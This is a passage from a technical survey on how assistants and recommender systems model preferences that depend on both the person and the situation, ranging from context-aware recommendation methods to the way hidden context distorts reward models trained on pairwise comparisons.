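Guessing would give 25% accuracy. Preferences that reflect the relevant trait help a great deal, and adding two unrelated ones to them did little harm, reducing Gemini's accuracy from 99.25% to 98%. Lengthening a mixed history from five preferences to 25 did not help Gemini, whose accuracy fell from 61.5% to 59.5%. The researchers see this as a sign that a model can perform worse when given too much raw history. But each figure is based on 400 answers, so a two-point gap could easily be chance. The researchers also assembled the histories from separately generated statements, so 25 of them might not describe one believable person, whereas 25 of Ana's own preferences would.

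The high accuracies depend on knowing which trait a question is about, and an assistant would have to work that out for itself. When Gemma relied on an ordinary search for preferences similar in meaning to the question, its accuracy was 30.25%. Training the search to find preferences that reflect the same trait raised this to 43%.

A larger problem is that the researchers built the link between personality and preference into the data. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro invent the preferences from personality traits, along with the questions and answers. They kept an item for testing only if the preference and the correct answer both clearly expressed the same trait and no wrong answer did. Anyone who knows the trait can therefore find the correct answer without knowing any preferences. Gemini did so 97.75% of the time when it saw only trait labels for the user and the four answers. Human annotators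 agreed with 95% of the labels in a sample of 200 preferences and their questions, but this shows only that the statements sound like the traits, not that real extraverts, for example, want to stand in front of the stage.

PACIFIC measures how well a model can use personality in a setting where personality determines preferences. Research on real people, such as Greb and colleagues' study of music listeners, suggests that personality and preferences are much more weakly related.

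Zhao and colleagues repeated their tests on PrefEval, an older set of preferences not written to express personality traits, using only those they could confidently assign to a trait. Gemma reached 74.6% with the ordinary search and 80.8% with the search trained on personality. The gain was about half as large as on PACIFIC, although there was also less room for improvement.

PACIFIC has no situations in which a user's wishes might change. The concertgoer *only* enjoys live music from the standing area, whether she goes with friends or takes her elderly mother. An assistant could therefore score 100% on PACIFIC and still wrongly book the standing area when she takes her mother.

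## How recommender systems model context

A ticket site that knew only a concertgoer's past bookings would also fail to predict what she would choose when taking her mother along. Developers of recommender systems have worked on this problem since about 2001, usually under the name *context-aware recommendation*. They have far larger records of people's choices than psychologists do, but they seldom know the circumstances in which a customer made a choice.

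### The basic prediction

Most recommender system methods build on a prediction that leaves out the situation. *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (Koren, 2009) gives the example of predicting how a user called Joe would rate the film *Titanic*. The average rating over all films is 3.7 stars. *Titanic* gets 0.5 stars more than the average film, and Joe gives 0.3 stars less than the average user, so the first estimate is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars.

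This estimate contains nothing about Joe's taste. The −0.3 is his *user bias*, which measures how generously he rates, and it lowers every film equally. Taste enters through *matrix factorization*, which gives each user and each item a short list of numbers, called a vector. One number might measure how romantic a film is, and the corresponding number for Joe how much he likes romance. The training procedure works the numbers out from the ratings alone, so many of them have no such obvious meaning. To find how well Joe and *Titanic* match, the system multiplies the corresponding numbers and adds up the products. Suppose that *Titanic* scores 1.0 for romance and 0.5 for spectacle, and Joe −0.6 and 0.4. The match is −0.6 + 0.2 = −0.4, which brings the prediction down to 3.5 stars:

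rating = overall mean + user bias + item bias + match of user and item

The situation can enter this sum in several places. Suppose Joe is choosing a film for Saturday evening with his girlfriend. People may rate everything a little higher on Saturdays, which raises the predicted ratings without changing the order of the films. Couples may enjoy romances more than people watching alone do, which moves *Titanic* up the list for every couple. Or Joe may like romances only when he watches with her. This last effect depends on the user, situation and item together, and it is the form that a person-by-situation interaction takes when people choose between items.

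### Three places to use the situation

*Context-Aware Recommender Systems* (Adomavicius, Mobasher and colleagues, 2011) describes in detail three designs that Adomavicius and Tuzhilin distinguished. A developer can filter the data by situation before making predictions, adjust the predictions afterwards to suit the situation, or make the situation part of the model.

The simplest approach is to filter the ratings first. To recommend a film for Saturday, the system uses only ratings from Saturdays, and any ordinary method can then be applied to them. But filtering leaves few ratings. The average Netflix user in Koren's data had rated 208 films. If a seventh of those ratings came from Saturdays, a quarter of the Saturday films were watched in a cinema, and half of those were watched with a girlfriend, filtering for all three would leave about four ratings. Adomavicius and colleagues describe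 two remedies. The system can widen the filter, for example from Saturday to the weekend, or use the unfiltered data wherever the filter makes predictions worse.

In *Comparing Context-Aware Recommender Systems in Terms of Accuracy and Diversity*, Panniello, Tuzhilin and Gorgoglione measured how much sparser the data became when split by context. For one of their datasets, 556 students browsed Amazon for four months and made simulated purchases. At the start of each session, they stated whether they were buying for themselves or for someone else, and for what purpose or for whom. Without these labels, 48% of the cells in the user-item table had an entry. Splitting the purchases into personal ones and gifts reduced this to 29%, and splitting them further, for example into gifts for a partner, a friend or a parent, reduced it to 16%.

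The second design predicts ratings from the whole record, then adjusts the results for the situation. If someone watches only comedies at weekends, the system can remove everything else from Saturday's list. Panniello and colleagues tested two versions, both of which use the share of similar users who chose an item in the same situation to estimate how likely the user is to choose it. One version removes items whose probability is too low, and the other multiplies each predicted rating by the probability. This design uses all the data in the first step, but doing so blends the user's tastes across situations. A film that Joe enjoys only with his girlfriend may get such a low initial prediction that it isn't recommended even after the adjustment.

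The third design trains a single model on all the data, with the situation as an extra input. The table shows each design's accuracy, averaged over the Amazon dataset and one from a European electronics shop. Accuracy is given as the F-measure, which is high when users choose most of what the system recommends and the system recommends most of what they choose.

| Design | Broad situations | Narrow situations |
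|---|---|---|
| Filter the data first | 40.2% | 28.3% |
| Remove unlikely items afterwards | 46.2% | 37.7% |
| Reweight predictions afterwards | 34.3% | 22.5% |
| Situation in the model (best of four versions) | 47.7% | 31.4% |

Every design lost between 18% and 34% of its accuracy when the situations became narrower, and removing items afterwards lost the least. Reweighting lost about a third, even though its first step uses all the data, probably because it relies heavily on probabilities that have to be estimated from the data for each narrow situation.

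No design performed best in every test. In an earlier test by members of the same team, reweighting did best and removing items did worst, the reverse of the result here. The ranking evidently depends on the data and implementation details, so a developer can't pick a design from the literature and expect it to perform best.

In all three designs, someone has to decide in advance which situations to distinguish. For the electronics shop, the chief executive chose them from experience, and October counted as "winter holiday". Adomavicius and colleagues ask whether a restaurant recommender should know what the diner is wearing, which is hard to say before trying. They also point out that people rarely have the chance or the wish to rate the same film several times in different situations. Recommender data therefore almost never have the crossed design with repeats needed to separate a user's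 own reaction to a situation from error.

### Combinations that nobody has observed

A thousand users, ten situations and a thousand items make ten million combinations, and the records will contain only a tiny fraction of them. A model with a separate number for each combination could learn nothing about the missing ones. A model that instead gives each user, situation and item a vector of ten numbers needs only 20,100 numbers, and every observation helps to estimate several of them.

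This is the idea behind the *factorization machine*, which Rendle (2010), in *Factorization Machines*, introduced. Its input is a long row of switches, with one turned on for the current user, one for the item and one for each feature of the situation. The standard version computes:

prediction = constant + weight of each active switch + match of each pair of active switches

Rendle gives the example of Alice, who has never rated *Star Trek*. Bob rated both *Star Wars* and *Star Trek* highly, which makes the two films' vectors more similar. Alice gave *Star Wars* one star, so the model predicts that she won't like *Star Trek* either.

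Rendle, Gantner and colleagues (2011) used factorization machines to model situations in *Fast context-aware recommendations with factorization machines*. The most accurate earlier method needed exponentially more computation as features of the situation were added. Factorization machines need only proportionally more, and they also made better predictions.

However, a model of pairs cannot fit both Ana and Carl. Ana prefers a short answer when hurried and a long one when studying, while Carl does the opposite. With the short and long answers as two items, the model can learn that Ana leans towards short answers and that hurry favours short answers. The remaining pair, Ana and hurry, adds the same amount to both answers' scores, so it cannot affect her choice. Hurry therefore shifts every user's preference in the same direction by the same amount, but fitting Ana and Carl would require shifts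 in opposite directions.

Rendle's general version also covers triples, and the computation it needs still grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. One number per input is then enough for this example. Ana, hurried and a short answer each get +1, while Carl, studying and a long answer each get −1, and the model multiplies the three numbers that apply. For a short answer, the product is +1 when Ana is hurried and −1 when Carl is hurried. Both signs flip when they are studying.

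The model has to learn these numbers from data. If its data on Ana comes only from between meetings, it estimates what she wants on Sunday from users who made similar choices when hurried. One of them is Dora, who wants 150 words fewer than Ana when studying. Sharing information between users helps when there is little data on each one, but it can't reveal how an unusual person behaves in a situation where nobody has observed them.

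Researchers are still refining how such models should behave when they have little data about a situation. *Weighted Tensor Decompositions for Context-aware Collaborative Filtering* (2025) compares zero and one as defaults for the numbers that represent a situation. In a model that multiplies these numbers with those for the user's taste, one is the more sensible default for an unfamiliar situation because it leaves the taste information unchanged, whereas zero erases it.

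### A stable part, a slow drift and a single day

Koren used the date, which is often the only thing a service records about the situation. His data came from a competition Netflix ran to improve its recommendations, and contained more than 100 million dated ratings of 17,770 films by about 480,000 customers over six years.

The usual way to handle changing tastes was to give old ratings less weight. Koren tried many rates of decay and found that predictions improved as the decay got slower, and were best with no decay. Users did change, but much of their old taste persisted. Old ratings also help the system learn about films. If someone gave two films high ratings in the same week, the films probably have something in common, even if the week was five years ago.

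Instead of discarding old ratings, Koren split each user's bias into three parts:

user bias on day *t* = stable part + slow drift + adjustment for day *t* alone

The drift depends on how far the day is from the user's average rating date. The single-day adjustment accounts for the tendency of a user's ratings on one day to cluster around one value. This may happen because the user was in a good mood, one rating influenced the next, or someone else in the household was using the account. Koren also let each film's popularity change from one ten-week period to the next.

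The errors below are root mean squared errors in stars, which give large misses the most weight. These models include only the biases and do not match users' tastes to items.

| What can change over time | Error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | .9799 |
| Film popularity | .9771 |
| Film popularity and slow user drift | .9731 |
| Film popularity, slow user drift and single-day adjustment | .9605 |

The single-day adjustment reduced the error about three times as much as the slow drift did. Koren then split each number in the user's taste vector into the same three parts. With 200 numbers per vector, the full model's error was .8799, compared with .8911 for the static version. That difference is larger than it looks, since Netflix's own system scored .9514 and the winning team needed almost three years to reach .8554. With only 10 numbers per vector, the full model (.8971) beat plain matrix factorization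 with 200 (.9009).

An adjustment for one past day can help a model predict a user's later ratings, even though the model sets the adjustment to zero on a new day, as Koren explains in a later version of *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*. If a user gave unusually high ratings one day, the model attributes them to that day and keeps them from distorting its estimate of the user's stable tendencies. This may not account for the whole gain in accuracy, because some of the test ratings came from days on which the model had seen other ratings by the same user.

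The method suits moods that don't recur. Ana wants long answers on Sundays, but a model that gave each Sunday its own adjustment would fit that preference one week and reset the adjustment to zero before the next. To carry the preference over, the model needs a term for the kind of day. Koren tried this too, with a separate user bias for each day of the week, and found no periodic effect that noticeably improved predictions.

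That result is little evidence of situational taste, because a weekday bias changes how generously a user rates films, not which films they prefer. The dates also record when people rated a film, which may not be the day they watched it. More generally, Koren found that much of the change over time was in the biases, and that changes in taste were the hardest to capture. The Netflix figures are therefore good evidence that separating lasting from passing effects improves predictions, but much of the passing effect was probably in how generously people rated. Those shifts in generosity are one source of the noise that Amatriain and colleagues reduced by asking people for their ratings again.

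### The current visit and the long history

*Session-based* models use only what a visitor has done during the current visit, so a shop can use them to make recommendations to someone it has never seen before. A recurrent neural network, for example, processes the clicks in order, updates an internal summary after each one and predicts the next. If a visitor has looked at three tents, the model will suggest a sleeping bag, regardless of what the visitor bought last year.

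Later systems combine such a model with a long-term profile. *Adaptive User Modeling with Long and Short-Term Preferences for Personalized Recommendation* (Yu et al., 2019) presents one called SLi-Rec. It uses *attention*, a mechanism that computes how much weight to give each input for each prediction, so the balance between the model and the profile can change.

A recommender's long-term and short-term parts each make up for a weakness in the other. *Disentangling Long and Short-Term Interests for Recommendation* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a user who always enjoys browsing electronics and is briefly interested in clothes. A system without the short-term part would keep showing this user electronics during a search for a jacket, while one without the long-term part would recommend too many clothes and neglect the electronics.

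But giving a model separate parts for long-term and short-term interests does not guarantee that they learn different things. Zheng and colleagues argue that earlier systems were trained without any check on what each part learned. Suppose the "long-term" part actually reflects 60% long-term and 40% short-term interests, and the "short-term" part reflects 40% long-term and 60% short-term. A developer who weights the parts 80 to 20 in favour of long-term interests then gets a mixture that is only 56% long-term.

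Nobody labels clicks as long-term or short-term, so Zheng and colleagues made substitute labels from the click history. The average of everything the user has clicked stands for the long-term interest, and the average of the last few items stands for the short-term one. The model represents each interest separately, and training penalizes it if either representation resembles the other's average more than its own. An attention network then weighs the two representations according to the history and the item under consideration. Recent clicks matter more while someone keeps browsing similar things, and the long history matters more when they switch to something different. On shopping and short-video data, the system beat the best competitor by more than 4% on NDCG, a standard measure of ranking quality that gives most credit for relevant items near the top of the list.

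In these systems, "short-term" refers to a user's recent requests rather than her current situation. Over her whole history, Ana has asked for answers averaging 195 words, and her last five requests before Sunday were all for 150. When she asks her first question about statistics on Sunday, both averages are far too low. After five questions the recent average has reached 600, and it is still 600 on Monday at 8:50, when she needs two lines before a meeting. The model adapts to each change only after several requests. It would do better to match Monday morning to similar situations in her history.

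### Recent systems

Language models have changed how recommender developers describe users' tastes. *PET* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2025), a project with researchers from TikTok, uses one to estimate how a person's attention will divide among topics. The topics come from a fixed list, such as 19 film genres or 1,311 kinds of business, because topics change less than individual videos do. The model reads the user's history and, in one version, evaluates each topic in turn. The system then converts the model's scores into shares that add up to 100%.

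For short videos, the researchers used 30 days of a user's activity to predict the next 14 days. On niche interests, the new system's NDCG, a measure of ranking quality, was seven times that of the platform's existing system. They present it as an addition to the existing system, which would still handle popular content. On public data about films and local businesses, the new system ranked topics up to 40% better than the same kind of language model asked directly for a ranked list.

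The resulting profile is easy for a person to read and can change with the user's interests. But it averages over two weeks, so it can't show that a user watches cooking videos at noon and comedy at midnight.

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta, separates lasting preferences from short-term ones. It starts from more than a million records of social media activity over 30 days, which Meta pooled and resampled so that nobody could trace them to individuals. A language model proposes preferences that might explain each action, and the researchers keep those that other actions support. An explicit action, such as a like, counts for one point, and an implicit one, such as watching to the end, counts for half a point. A lasting preference needs 20 points if the evidence is explicit and 50 if it is implicit. A short-term interest, such as one in a place the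 user is about to visit, needs 3.

The thresholds protect against inferring too much from a few clicks, but they don't account for how varied the occasions were. Twenty explicit requests for brevity would count as a lasting preference even if Ana made all of them between meetings.

### When the record misleads

Gifts are the standard example of purchases that can be mistaken for the buyer's own taste. Panniello and colleagues could separate gifts from other purchases because the students in their study said what each session was for. A real shop usually has to guess, as when someone buys heavy metal tickets for a brother. Adomavicius and colleagues note that even a user's own purchases can mislead, since the books someone buys for their children may not help predict which books they want for work.

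Shared accounts raise a related problem because differences between people can look like variation within one person. Koren describes a household account as a kind of composite user with several tastes. If a parent and a child take turns using an account, the system might conclude that one subscriber's taste swings between crime dramas and cartoons. Koren's model partly addresses this by assuming that ratings close together in time come from the same person, but that assumption fails if the family watches together.

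A system may also infer the situation and get it wrong. Adomavicius and colleagues describe a music recommender that guesses whether its user is depressed, content, exuberant or anxious from data such as temperature, humidity, noise, weather and time of day. Wrong guesses distort estimates most for rare situations. Suppose an assistant mislabels a fifth of Ana's hurried requests as studying, and a fifth of her studying requests as hurried. Of every 100 requests she makes, 90 are hurried, so 18 of those are labelled studying, along with only 8 real studying requests. The average length for requests labelled studying is then about 290 words instead of 600, while the average for those labelled hurried is about 160 instead of 150. An assistant that identifies the situation correctly 80% of the time would still give Ana less than half the explanation she wants on Sunday.

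Even skipping a video is ambiguous, because a person may skip out of dislike, distraction or lack of time. Jiang and colleagues, who found that nearly 64% of their records were skips, therefore ignore single skips and count only strong, repeated patterns. Clicks can also mislead, because people do not always click on what they would choose on reflection.

The system's recommendations also shape the data it learns from. According to a figure Koren cites, recommendations accounted for 60% of Netflix's rentals, so the system had already predicted that customers would like most of what they could rate. Zhang and colleagues describe how this favours popular material. The system shows it more, users click on it more, and those clicks are used as further evidence of demand in the next round of training. The same loop can preserve a mistaken profile, because a listener who never gets a slow song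 at night has no chance to show that they would play one.

### From a catalogue to a conversation

Some of these methods transfer easily to assistants. An assistant with few observations of Ana on Sundays can use observations from her weekends, then what most people want when studying, much as a film recommender widens its filter. It can keep old observations and label them instead of gradually giving them less weight. It can also use data from similar users, though Dora's example suggests doing so with caution.

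The way recommender systems model items transfers badly to assistants. A film in the Netflix data had 5,600 ratings on average, enough to learn its bias and vector, but an assistant writes a new response for each request, and usually only one person sees it, once. The developer has to describe responses by features they share, such as length, tone or technical level, or have a language model judge the text. Using features can simplify the problem. If the model predicts how many words a user wants instead of scoring each response, Ana's pattern depends only on the combination of user and situation, which a model of pairs can represent. The developer still has to choose the right features, just as the restaurant recommender's developer had to decide about clothes.

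Users of an AI assistant can state their context directly, whereas a Netflix customer had no way to add "but I was watching with my mother" to a star rating. In 2011, Adomavicius and colleagues imagined a restaurant recommender that learns in conversation that its user is on a romantic date and stops suggesting noisy places. More recently, Jiang and colleagues tested systems in which people tell their social media feed to show more of a topic or to stop showing it, and they report strong potential. Such statements help most if the assistant stores them with the choice that followed. For example, storing "five minutes until my meeting" with a request for a two-line answer labels the request with its context, which recommender developers have usually had to guess.

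Users will often leave it out, though, which makes the assistant's task harder than a video service's. A feed can show cooking and comedy side by side and let the user pick, but an assistant normally gives one answer, so a wrong guess about the situation affects everything the user reads. The assistant can reduce this risk by putting a two-line answer first and the full explanation below, so that Ana can stop after the short answer on Tuesday and keep reading on Sunday.

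## How mixing person and situation distorts learned reward

Like recommender data, the choices that train a reward model seldom include a record of the situation. The resulting error in the learned rewards can be calculated using the Bradley-Terry formula, under which someone who values one response 2 units above another picks it 88% of the time.

### One reward for two situations

Suppose that all users share Ana and Ben's tastes. When they ask what a standard deviation is, hurried users value a brief answer 2 units above a full one, and studying users value the full answer 2 units above the brief one. Hurried users made 70% of the choices in the developer's data, but the data don't record who was in a hurry. The brief answer then wins

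0.70 × 88% + 0.30 × 12% = 65% of comparisons

To reproduce a 65% preference for the brief answer, a Bradley-Terry model must give that answer a reward ln(.65/.35), or about 0.62, higher than the longer one. The reward model applies this difference to everyone who asks the question. It is less than a third of the true difference for a hurried user, and it has the wrong sign for a studying user, who prefers the longer answer.

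Collecting more data of the same kind would only pin down the +0.63 more precisely. The learned difference depends on how many of the choosers were in a hurry, even though nobody's tastes change:

| Choices made in a hurry | Brief answer wins | Learned reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | −0.63 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 65% | +0.63 |
| 90% | 80% | +1.41 |
| 99% | 87% | +1.93 |

A developer might collect comparisons from labellers who have plenty of time to read, then release the assistant to people who use it in the ten minutes between meetings. The reward model would then score full answers higher, even though these users mostly want brief ones.

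The +0.63 is a reasonable estimate of the average preference in the data, which is 0.70 × 2 − 0.30 × 2 = +0.8. If the assistant had to give everyone the same answer, the brief one would be the right choice. But it can give different answers, and if the situation had been recorded, the same choices would have given +2 for hurried users and −2 for users who were studying.

### Opposite characters for the same taste

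Training a separate reward model for each user does not necessarily avoid this. If Ana is in a hurry for 90% of her requests and Ben for 10% of his, her model learns +1.41 in favour of brief answers and his learns −1.41, although their tastes are identical.

Personal models do help in this example. If the developer pooled equal numbers of choices from Ana and Ben, the brief answer would win exactly half the time and the model would learn no preference. The personal models favour the right kind of answer for nine requests in ten. They favour the wrong kind for the remaining tenth, which includes every request Ana makes while studying and every request Ben makes in a hurry.

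An ordinary test would hardly reveal the problem. If the developer checks Ana's model on more of her choices from the same weeks, it will be right 80% of the time by always predicting that she chooses the brief answer. A model that knew her situation would be right 88% of the time, but the developer could easily attribute the eight extra points of error to careless clicking.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, call this kind of problem *confounding*, where a hidden variable affects both what people ask and which responses they prefer. In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics, get responses full of jargon, and like such detail more than other people do. A reward model trained on those choices may learn that jargon suits anyone who asks about the topic. In Ana's case, the hidden variable is her calendar, which affects when she writes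 to the assistant and how much she wants to read.

### Strong preferences count little more than weak ones

Comparisons also lose information about how much a choice matters. Suppose users ask how to reset a laptop. A quick answer gives only the steps, while a careful one first explains how to back up files. On 60% of occasions, the user has a backup and values the quick answer 3 units above the careful one. On the other 40%, the user has no backup, and the quick answer is 10 units worse.

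Users with a backup pick the quick answer 95% of the time, and users without one almost never do. Since 60% of users have a backup, the quick answer wins 57% of comparisons, and the learned reward for it is 0.29 higher than for the alternative. But its average value relative to the alternative is 0.60 × 3 − 0.40 × 10 = −2.2, so the learned difference has the wrong sign even for a developer who cares only about the average.

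This happens because the logistic curve flattens as preferences get stronger. A preference of 3 already makes a choice 95% certain, so raising it to 10 adds at most five percentage points. The wish to avoid losing one's files therefore counts for hardly more than the wish to avoid a few unnecessary paragraphs.

### Why the reward follows the Borda count

These examples are cases of a general result about hidden context by Siththaranjan and colleagues. They write the value of a response as *u*(*a*, *z*), where *a* is the information the reward model receives and *z* is the hidden context, which varies from one comparison to the next. The hidden context can include the chooser's identity, the day of the week, the instructions a labeller was following, or a momentary slip. Given *z*, the person picks whichever response has the higher value. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026)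 lists situational factors among hidden contexts, alongside annotator type and the marking scheme.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard training ranks responses by their *Borda count*, a measure named after an old voting rule:

Borda count of *a* = average chance that *a* wins against another available response

The model fits the data best when the average chance of winning it predicts for each response equals the share of comparisons that response won. A higher reward always means a higher predicted chance of winning, so the response that won more often must get the higher reward.

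The Borda count can also be written as an average over situations, but it averages a response's percentile among the available responses instead of its value. The quick reset instructions rank last for a user without a backup whether they are slightly worse than the alternatives or catastrophic.

The Borda count and the average rank responses the same way when the hidden context adds an independent disturbance to each response's value, drawn from the same distribution for every response and with no unusual shape. Random misjudgements might fit this condition, but hurry does not, because it raises the value of brief answers while lowering that of full ones. In the answer-length example, the two rankings still favour the same response, but only because hurried and studying users care equally strongly.

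Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. They acknowledge that ranking by average value can let a few people with extreme preferences decide for everyone. That objection is weaker when the average covers occasions in one person's life, because Ana would presumably accept some extra reading on most days to avoid losing her files once.

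### What later work added and disputed

The Borda result is older than language models. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation behind it to Zermelo and note that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, in both cases for data that fit the Bradley-Terry model. Anderson and colleagues later stated the theorem in its general form. Siththaranjan and colleagues added the link to reward models and to everything missing from those models' inputs.

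Halpern and colleagues also stress that the theorem describes an ideal case, with unlimited comparisons and a reward that can be set freely for each response. A real reward model computes all its rewards from the same parameters, so fitting one comparison better can worsen the fit to another. Ge and colleagues proved that a simple model of this kind can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees on the right order. Even when rewards can be set freely, the direction of an error can be hard to predict. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four responses of two kinds, in which the preference data lean towards one kind but the fitted rewards are higher on average for the other.

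A response's Borda count also depends on which responses it is compared with. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) give an example with three possible responses in which raising one response's share of the comparisons from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the other two. They also estimated preferences from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions and found that changing how often each option appears could alter the Borda ranking for 20% of the questions. A developer who generates more medium-length responses for labellers to compare could therefore change whether brief or full answers score higher.

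Another of their examples concerns summaries, and it works equally well if one person's three situations replace their three types of user:

| Value of each summary | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a hurry | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Studying | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Idly curious | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average, if equally common | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average value, but it gets the highest reward because it wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the other two. The assistant would therefore give this person a medium summary every time, even though they never wanted one much.

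*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) gives an example in which the Borda count doesn't select the option with the highest total value, because that option never comes first on any query. The error therefore isn't always a drift towards the middle.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, reached a less pessimistic result by measuring how much average value the developer can lose. Siththaranjan and colleagues assumed that people always pick what is better for them at that moment, so a choice doesn't show how strong the preference is. Gölz and colleagues instead modelled each person's choices with Bradley-Terry noise. People with weaker preferences then pick the option they like less more often, so the data contain some information about preference strength.

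Suppose that values run from 0 to 1 and that, 99.3% of the time, people pick the best possible response over the worst. By their formulas, a developer who picks the Borda winner always gets at least about a sixth of the best achievable average value. When there are many responses, no method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee much more than two-fifths of that value. These are worst-case guarantees, and typical losses may be far smaller.

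*Nash learning from human feedback* has the best guarantee. It trains an assistant to do as well as possible in direct comparisons with any rival, rather than to maximize a single score. It wouldn't help with either of the two-answer examples, because when one response beats every other by a majority, this method always chooses it. Studying users would still get brief answers, and users without a backup would still get the quick reset instructions.

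### A range instead of a single score

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed *distributional preference learning*, in which the model gives each response a range of possible values instead of one number. In the simpler version, the range is a bell curve with a mean μ and a spread σ, and the model's predicted chance that *a* beats *b* is

P(*a* over *b*) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. The spread represents how much the response's value changes with the hidden context. It is different from the uncertainty that comes from having little data, and it doesn't disappear as the data grow.

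They tested the method on a dataset from Anthropic in which some labellers had judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. When the two sets of judgements are pooled, the labeller's instructions become hidden context. They then gave the models pairs of responses to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick an assistant into answering harmfully, and counted how often each model preferred the harmful response.

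| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, mean value | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious value | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional rows are for a version that replaces the bell curve with a set of fixed values, each with its own probability. The cautious value is the 1st percentile, near the bottom of a response's range. A harmful but helpful response has a wide range, so using the cautious value lowers its score. Judged by mean values alone, the distributional model did worse on jailbreaks than the standard one, so the benefit came from modelling the range and scoring by the cautious value together.

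The method also estimates how much of the variation in value the visible text explains. The bell-curve version's estimates were 89% for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data and 53% for the two combined. The lower combined figure correctly indicates that something is missing from the pooled data.

Caution makes sense for jailbreaks because a harmful answer is the worse mistake. For Ana, neither a short answer nor a long one is the safe choice, and a model that avoided bad outcomes in both situations might well give the medium answer. The developer could learn from the range that the value of brevity varies, but not that it is high on Tuesday and low on Sunday.

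Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, point out that a separate range for each response also doesn't record which high values belong together. If some users like brief answers and some like answers without examples, the ranges can't show whether these are the same users. They accept that this doesn't matter when scoring a single response, but it does matter over a sequence of steps. A conversation with a user who stays hurried throughout is arguably such a sequence.

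Their alternative is to learn a set of complete reward functions. The algorithm starts with many candidates, goes through the recorded choices in random order, and at each choice keeps only the candidates that fit it. Repeating this with new orders, and slightly altering the remaining candidates each time, produces a varied set. For Ana's data, it might find one reward function for when she is in a hurry and another for when she is studying. The developer would still have to work out that these reflect two situations rather than two people, and which situation applies now.

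### Recovering how much people care

Richer data can restore some of the lost information about preference strength. Shirali and colleagues proved that linking two choices by the same person lets a developer estimate how much preferences vary between people and partly correct for it. In an experiment with simulated users who liked long, short or medium texts, an ordinary reward model agreed with the true average preference on 89.6% of test pairs. Training on labels that all three types agreed on raised this to 93.9%, so pooling lowered agreement by about four percentage points.

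Correcting for hidden situations would require the linked choices to come from the same occasion. If users differ only in their situation, one user's choices on unrelated days look as independent as choices by two strangers, so the correction would have no effect.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, therefore study repeated comparisons by one user on one task. Someone who picks the same response ten times out of ten probably has a stronger preference than someone who picks it six times. They prove that the number of repeats needed in the worst case grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. One of their methods converts *W* wins in *d* repeats into an estimate of strength:

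(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*W*) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(*d* − *W*))

This works poorly for very strong preferences. With ten repeats, the expected estimate is about 2.5 for a true preference of 3 and only 2.9 for a true preference of 10. In the laptop example, the method would favour the quick answer until each user had judged the same pair nearly 50 times on each occasion. Real users give far fewer judgements. Aiyer and Shao note that one early dataset from LM Arena, a website where people compare models, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Their proofs also treat repeated judgements as independent, but people remember what they picked a minute ago.

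Response times might provide the same information and be easier to collect. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use a standard psychological model in which a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold and then chooses. People with strong preferences reach the threshold sooner. The researchers prove that choices and response times together reveal the average preference, even if each person is anonymous and chooses only once. Their method also worked on simulated data and on a set of real decisions between smaller payments now and larger ones later.

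The proof assumes that everyone has the same threshold, which is doubtful when their situations differ. Someone with a meeting in five minutes probably settles for less evidence before choosing. The method would then wrongly treat Ana's haste as a sign of strong feeling and give her choices too much weight. The researchers discuss adjustments for unequal thresholds, but a developer would first need to know that the thresholds differ.

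### What optimization does to the errors

A learned difference of +0.63 looks modest, but the next stage of training can turn it into nearly uniform behaviour. Halpern and colleagues give the standard result for training that rewards high scores and penalizes departures from the original model:

new probability of a response ∝ original probability × e^(*k* × reward)

Here *k* measures how strongly training pursues the reward. Suppose that the original model gave brief and full answers equally often, and likewise the quick and careful reset instructions:

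| Strength *k* | Brief answers | Quick reset answers | Average value compared with always giving the careful reset answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | −1.1 |
| 1 | 65% | 57% | −1.3 |
| 5 | 96% | 81% | −1.8 |
| 10 | 99.8% | 95% | −2.1 |

At *k* = 5, 96% of studying users get a brief answer. In the reset example, stronger training makes the average user worse off, but a developer who watched only the reward model's score would see it keep rising.

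Developers limit how far training can move a model from its original version, partly as a safeguard, but this limit can also make things worse. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses. Labellers mostly compare A and B with C, which most people prefer to both. A has some value for the majority, but B wins slightly more often against C because a tiny minority loves it, so B gets a higher reward than A. This does no harm if the assistant can give C. But if the original model almost never produced C, the limit effectively restricts the assistant to A and B, and it gives B because of the higher reward. Across a series of such cases, the loss grows exponentially with how decisive people's choices are. The loss arises because the comparisons labellers made differ greatly from the choice the assistant faces.

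### Noise, disagreement or a hidden situation

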